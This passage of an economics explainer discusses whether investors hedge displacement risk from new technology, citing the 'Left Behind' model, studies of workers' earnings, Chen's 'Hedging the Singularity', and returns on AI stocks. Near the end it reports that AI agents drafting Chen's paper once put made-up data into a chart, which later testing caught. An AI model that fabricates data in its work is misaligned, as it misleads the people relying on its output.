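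Kakhbod and colleagues find that industries with more creative destruction have wider gaps between firms, but they find no clear link to average productivity growth. This fits what "Left Behind" says about winners and losers better than what it says about growth. Innovation could still bring gains, because comparing industries in the same year would miss benefits that spread across the economy. The study also doesn't show who receives the gains or whether investors pay to protect themselves against displacement. Kakhbod and colleagues leave the pricing of that risk to future work.

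### Do investors really pay for protection?

The model requires that investors accept lower returns on stocks that gain from embodied progress. Economists have long debated such advances, which they also call investment-specific technology shocks. In *Growth Opportunities, Technology Shocks, and Asset Prices*, Kogan and Papanikolaou argued that these shocks affect growth opportunities differently from existing assets, and that this explains why stocks with similar growth prospects move together. They reported that the data confirmed the model in that paper.

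Garlappi and Song (2017), in *Can Investment Shocks Explain the Cross Section of Equity Returns?*, tested three measures of investment shocks and found that none explained the value premium between 1964 and 2012. Over the longer period from 1930 to 2012, one of their two macroeconomic measures explained a sizeable part of it. The results changed with the period, the choice of stocks and the statistical method, and Garlappi and Song suspected that the measures were faulty.

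Garlappi and Song's next paper, *Investment Shocks and Asset Prices* (2019), was a more direct challenge. It used firms' investment to estimate how exposed their returns were to these advances, and found that value firms were more exposed than growth firms. Loualiche (2018), discussing that paper in *Risk Exposure to Investment Shocks*, notes that the insurance explanation works only if growth firms gain more from these advances. If value firms gain more, their higher returns must instead be a reward for that exposure.

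"Left Behind" estimates embodied progress mainly from movements in investment and consumption, and its tests use patents, so it doesn't depend on the measures that Garlappi and Song criticise. But the direct evidence that growth stocks do better when innovation speeds up comes from a patent measure built on share prices. Garlappi and Song used investment data and reached the opposite conclusion. Until someone explains why the two methods give opposite results, the claim that growth stocks insure investors against new technology remains in doubt.

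## Does the argument extend to workers and to the gains from AI?

In "Left Behind", rising wages partly protect working households, but those wages depend on workers moving freely from old projects to new ones. Real workers often have skills that are worth most in their current job.

Kogan and Papanikolaou have since studied such workers with Brice Green and Lawrence Schmidt of MIT, in *Winners and Losers: Competition, Creative Destruction, and Labor Income Risk*. The title resembles that of early versions of "Left Behind", but the project is separate and has its own model. In the February 2026 version, Kogan and colleagues use Social Security earnings records from 1980 to 2020 to follow about 780,000 Americans aged 25 to 55 who worked for listed firms.

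They measure innovation by the stock market value of a firm's patents relative to its assets. For each worker, they compare average earnings over the next five years with average earnings over the previous three, including pay from any later employer. They estimate how this change differs among workers of similar age and past pay when their own firm, or its rivals in the same industry, innovates more. The table shows the five-year effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in innovation.

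| | Own firm innovates more | Rivals innovate more |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | +5.6% | −4.1% |
| Earnings of its existing workers | +0.8% | −1.2% |
| Earnings of workers in the top 5% by pay | +2.6% | −4.0% |
| Chance of losing the job involuntarily | −0.33 points | +0.81 points |

Each 1% of extra profit from a firm's own innovation raises its workers' earnings by about 0.14%, while each 1% of profit lost to rivals lowers them by about 0.29%. Hiring explains much of the difference. When a firm expands, new hires receive part of the gain, but when it shrinks, its existing workers bear the whole loss. The losses also last longer. After ten years, rivals' innovation still lowers workers' earnings by 1.2%, while the gain from their own firm's innovation has faded to 0.6%.

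A 1.2% loss is about $720 a year for someone earning $60,000, but losses are uneven. Rivals' innovation lowers earnings growth by 0.8 points for the median worker and by 2.2 points at the fifth percentile, where workers were already doing badly. Among top earners, the losses are about 2 and 7.1 points. Kogan and colleagues argue that top earners lose more because they tend to be in jobs that suit them unusually well, so their next-best job pays much less.

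The records don't give the reason a job ended, so the study counts a departure as involuntary if the worker changes employer and has earnings growth in the bottom fifth. This measure therefore partly repeats the earnings result. The study also compares workers within the same year, so it would miss an advance that raised everyone's wages. It doesn't refute the claim in "Left Behind" that wages rise on average, but it shows that a general rise would protect some workers much less than others.

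This matters for share prices because high earners are also likely to own shares. If their pay falls when rivals innovate, the lost pay adds to their displacement risk instead of offsetting it, which would strengthen the argument of "Left Behind". This is an inference, because the economy in the 2026 model grows steadily and has no economy-wide risk that share prices could reflect. The closest support comes from an earlier version of the project, *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020), which estimated that workers would want financial protection against bursts of innovation.

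In the 2026 model, a temporary subsidy that helps firms improve their own products benefits workers almost as much as it would if they could insure their earnings, but one that helps firms take products from rivals makes most workers worse off. High earners would give up several percent of their yearly consumption to avoid the second subsidy, while lower-paid workers often gain from it because they get a new chance at a better job.

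### Papanikolaou on AI and jobs

Papanikolaou's work on AI suggests large shifts between jobs but no collapse in employment. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that demand for tasks exposed to AI fell between 2010 and 2023, but firms using AI became more productive and hired more, so the overall effect on employment was modest. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Markets*, predict that AI will favour lower-paid, less-educated and more male-dominated occupations, reversing the pattern of the twentieth century. In *What jobs will be most affected by AI?*, a podcast by Eberly, Kinder and colleagues (November 2025), Papanikolaou called this prediction the most speculative part of the work and stressed that it compares occupations and does not forecast total employment. He also doubted that AI could do entry-level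 work without someone checking it, and pointed out that firms need junior staff to train as managers. *Labor, Despite AI*, a set of slides by Chequer, Herkenhoff, Papanikolaou and colleagues (July 2026), reports that at firms adopting AI in 2021 and 2022, the most exposed workers had wage growth 2 to 3% higher than their colleagues, although exposed workers lost out at shrinking firms. In the slides' simulations, unemployment stays below 6.5% in the long run even if AI improves dramatically over 20 years, and a 0.7% tax on profits and data sales pays for insurance against job loss.

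The simulations assume that AI must keep learning from data that workers generate, so workers stay valuable even as AI takes over more of their tasks. If AI can improve without much new human data, one of the main reasons for the forecast no longer holds. The wage data also end in 2023, too early to show much about current systems.

Newer data give more reason to worry about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the earlier evidence on rivals' innovation, the highest-paid workers lost most, so past displacement may be a poor guide to who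 loses from AI.

Papanikolaou appears not to have publicly applied "Left Behind" to AI. His research page mentions AI only in connection with employment. His business school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, covered the ideas behind the paper in 2017, and the later articles it lists on his AI research are about jobs.

### Chen's "Hedging the Singularity"

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, is the most direct attempt to connect this kind of model with AI. It cites "Left Behind" but builds mainly on the 2012 model by Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, in which investors cannot buy a stake in future innovators. In Chen's version, the public can buy listed AI stocks but not founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies.

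Chen studies a sudden leap in AI, which he calls a singularity. In his main example, total output rises by 50% but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Dividends from AI stocks more than triple, while those from other stocks rise by only 20%.

Chen assumes a relative risk aversion of 4, which means that a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before. AI stocks pay most in that situation, so investors bid up their prices. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8.

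Almost all of this gap comes from the missing insurance. If the household kept its full share of output, Chen's equations would put the price-dividend ratio of AI stocks only about 4% above that of other stocks. The risk of extinction also narrows the gap, because a hedge is worthless if nobody survives to use it. If a fifth of singularities ended in extinction, the price-dividend ratio of AI stocks would be 1.7 times that of other stocks, instead of twice.

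This version needs weaker assumptions about preferences than "Left Behind". Households don't have to care about relative consumption, because the leap makes them poorer in absolute terms, and their risk aversion is far below the 57 in the fitted 2020 model. But Chen assumes the size of households' losses, whereas "Left Behind" derives them from firms' investment and the payments to inventors. His evidence on prices is also weak. The technology-heavy NASDAQ rose about 50% more than the S&P 500 from 2015, but faster earnings growth could explain much of the difference.

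Chen also considers whether households would rather stop AI. In another example, a good singularity is more than twice as likely as a bad one, yet a cautious household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent both. It would accept AI if it could insure against the bad outcome. Support for slowing AI could therefore be a reasonable response to a risk that people cannot insure against.

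Chen admits that this result, Proposition 3, is incorrect as written. He says it holds if extinction is left out, and that he should have told the AI agents to leave it out. One problem is that the model gives extinction a value of zero and every positive level of consumption a negative value, so extinction ranks above survival. The numerical example also needs to be redone, because it includes a 5% risk of extinction.

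Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly drafted and revised the body of Chen's paper. Chen wrote the outline, the preface, most of an appendix and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected some errors by hand. One early draft had made-up data in its opening chart, which later rounds of testing caught. The basic pricing argument can be checked with a few lines of arithmetic, but the extensions deserve more caution.

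### The case for transfers

Households cannot buy the missing insurance, so Chen proposes that the government provide it by taxing AI owners after a singularity and giving the money to everyone else. He argues that such transfers are normally too wasteful, but that explosive growth would make the waste affordable.

His more extreme example shows why. Output rises tenfold, but the household's share falls so far that its consumption halves. A 30% tax on AI owners, with 27% of the revenue wasted, would leave the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before the singularity.

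Explosive growth may matter less than Chen suggests, however. In his main example, output rises by only 50%, but the same tax with the same waste would still turn the household's 25% loss into a gain of about 5%. The transfer is effective because AI owners have so much to tax, which can also be true with moderate growth.

The model leaves out two harder problems. The tax might discourage people from building AI, and the government might be unable to collect it after a small group has gained most of the economy's income. A household that worried about either problem would still want a hedge.

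### Is AI progress embodied in new capital?

Progress in AI is partly embodied in new capital. New chips and data centres are clearly new capital, and they make older ones less valuable. A better model that runs on existing chips is closer to disembodied progress, because the owners of those chips benefit too. A law firm that uses AI through the internet needs hardly any new equipment of its own to benefit from the progress.

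But buying access to AI may not be enough to benefit from it. In the American business surveys that Chequer and colleagues use, 49% of the firms that relied heavily on AI did their own AI research and development. If most firms must build new systems and collect data before they benefit, AI is embodied in a broader sense, and firms with old systems will fall behind. These surveys are from 2023 and earlier, and ready-made AI tools may have reduced the need for such investment since then.

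A more basic difficulty is that old capital in "Left Behind" loses value because new projects push up wages. If AI replaces workers, it could hold wages down and make old projects cheaper to run. Owners of old capital would then lose mainly because customers switched to firms with better products, and the 2020 model rules out such switching.

### Who gets the gains, and can the public buy a share?

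Ownership of AI companies gives a rough idea of how much of the gains from AI goes to inventors, a term "Left Behind" uses broadly. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and staff and other investors about 47%. Everyone but Microsoft held about 73%, close to the inventors' share of 77% in the fitted model.

The resemblance is probably a coincidence. Some of the other investors, such as SoftBank, are listed companies. Ownership of a whole company also differs from the share of a new project's value that the model measures. Chip makers and cloud providers, many of them listed, earn money from AI before OpenAI's owners do.

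The public can own a good part of the AI industry. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are publicly listed. Investors can hold an indirect stake in OpenAI through Microsoft, and in Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet. These stakes are diluted, because someone who buys Microsoft shares mostly buys its other businesses. When an AI company lists its own shares, the public can buy in directly, but the price already reflects the company's success so far, and the gains from that success go to the founders, staff and early investors.

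Chen's premise that the public cannot buy private AI equity is therefore too strong if it means the public has no exposure at all, but reasonable if it means the public cannot get early, undiluted exposure. "Left Behind" concerns a stricter limit, because nobody can buy shares in AI companies that don't exist yet, or in their future founders' ideas.

For many households, the more immediate problem is that they own hardly any shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the bottom half of Americans own about 1% of stock market wealth, and that Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, said AI's early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure. A household with no savings cannot protect itself by buying shares, even if every AI company is listed. The transfers that Chen proposes would help such a household, but new financial products would do little for it.

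### What have AI stocks earned?

If investors treat AI stocks as insurance, those stocks should earn less on average than others, as growth stocks do in "Left Behind". So far they have earned much more. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. Their data on AI use came from OpenRouter, a service that connects users with more than 400 AI models.

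Borri and colleagues found that the fifth of companies most exposed to AI use had stock returns about 0.6% a week higher than the least exposed fifth, or more than 30% a year. The gap was still 0.49% a week after they allowed for returns on technology shares, and 0.35% after they allowed for chip makers. Exposure was highest in retail. The gap was only about 0.1% a week in other developed markets and was statistically insignificant in emerging markets.

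Borri and colleagues contrast this result with the low returns that "Left Behind" predicts for stocks that gain from embodied progress. But just over two years of returns is too short a record to settle whether that prediction holds. If AI advanced faster than investors expected, AI stocks would have done well even if investors had bought them as insurance and expected low returns, just as fire insurance pays out more in a year with many fires.

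Growing fear of displacement could have the same effect, because more people wanting the hedge would bid up AI stocks, producing high returns during the rise and lower returns afterwards. Price movements around new models partly fit the good-news explanation, since the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around releases by leading AI developers. But a gap of 0.34% a week remains when Borri and colleagues exclude the weeks of those releases, so announcements alone don't explain it. They also accept that investors may have been revising their views about which companies AI would help.

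### If AI has the ideas

In "Left Behind", inventors have bargaining power because they can leave. An AI system cannot leave and take its ideas to a rival, and its owner can sell it or borrow against it.

This paragraph is an inference, not a finding of the 2020 paper. If AI systems produce most of the valuable ideas, inventors' share of the gains could shrink, and more could go to whoever owns the models, chips, data and energy supplies. Many of those assets can be traded, so investors would be able to buy claims on more of the gains from new ideas than they can in "Left Behind". Those who held a broad range of shares would then be better protected against falling behind.

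People who live on wages would be at risk if AI lowered the value of their work. Households in "Left Behind" can sell claims on their future wages, but real people mostly cannot, and this missing market would leave them exposed to the loss. Those with few assets would be hurt most.

This change may be slow or incomplete. Talented people still decide which AI systems to build, and the companies that own the best systems can stay private. Chen's own paper is a small example of how people and AI now divide the work. The agents turned a page and a half of instructions into proofs, charts and text. But Chen found that they lacked the judgment to respond well to a referee's criticism, so people who have that judgment can still charge for it.

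Land is another possible hedge for a household that doubts it can choose the winning AI companies. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman mention it because it is useful with any technology. Newly rich AI owners would also compete for land, pushing up its price. But land under an office district could lose value if AI emptied the offices, while land near a power supply suitable for data centres could gain.
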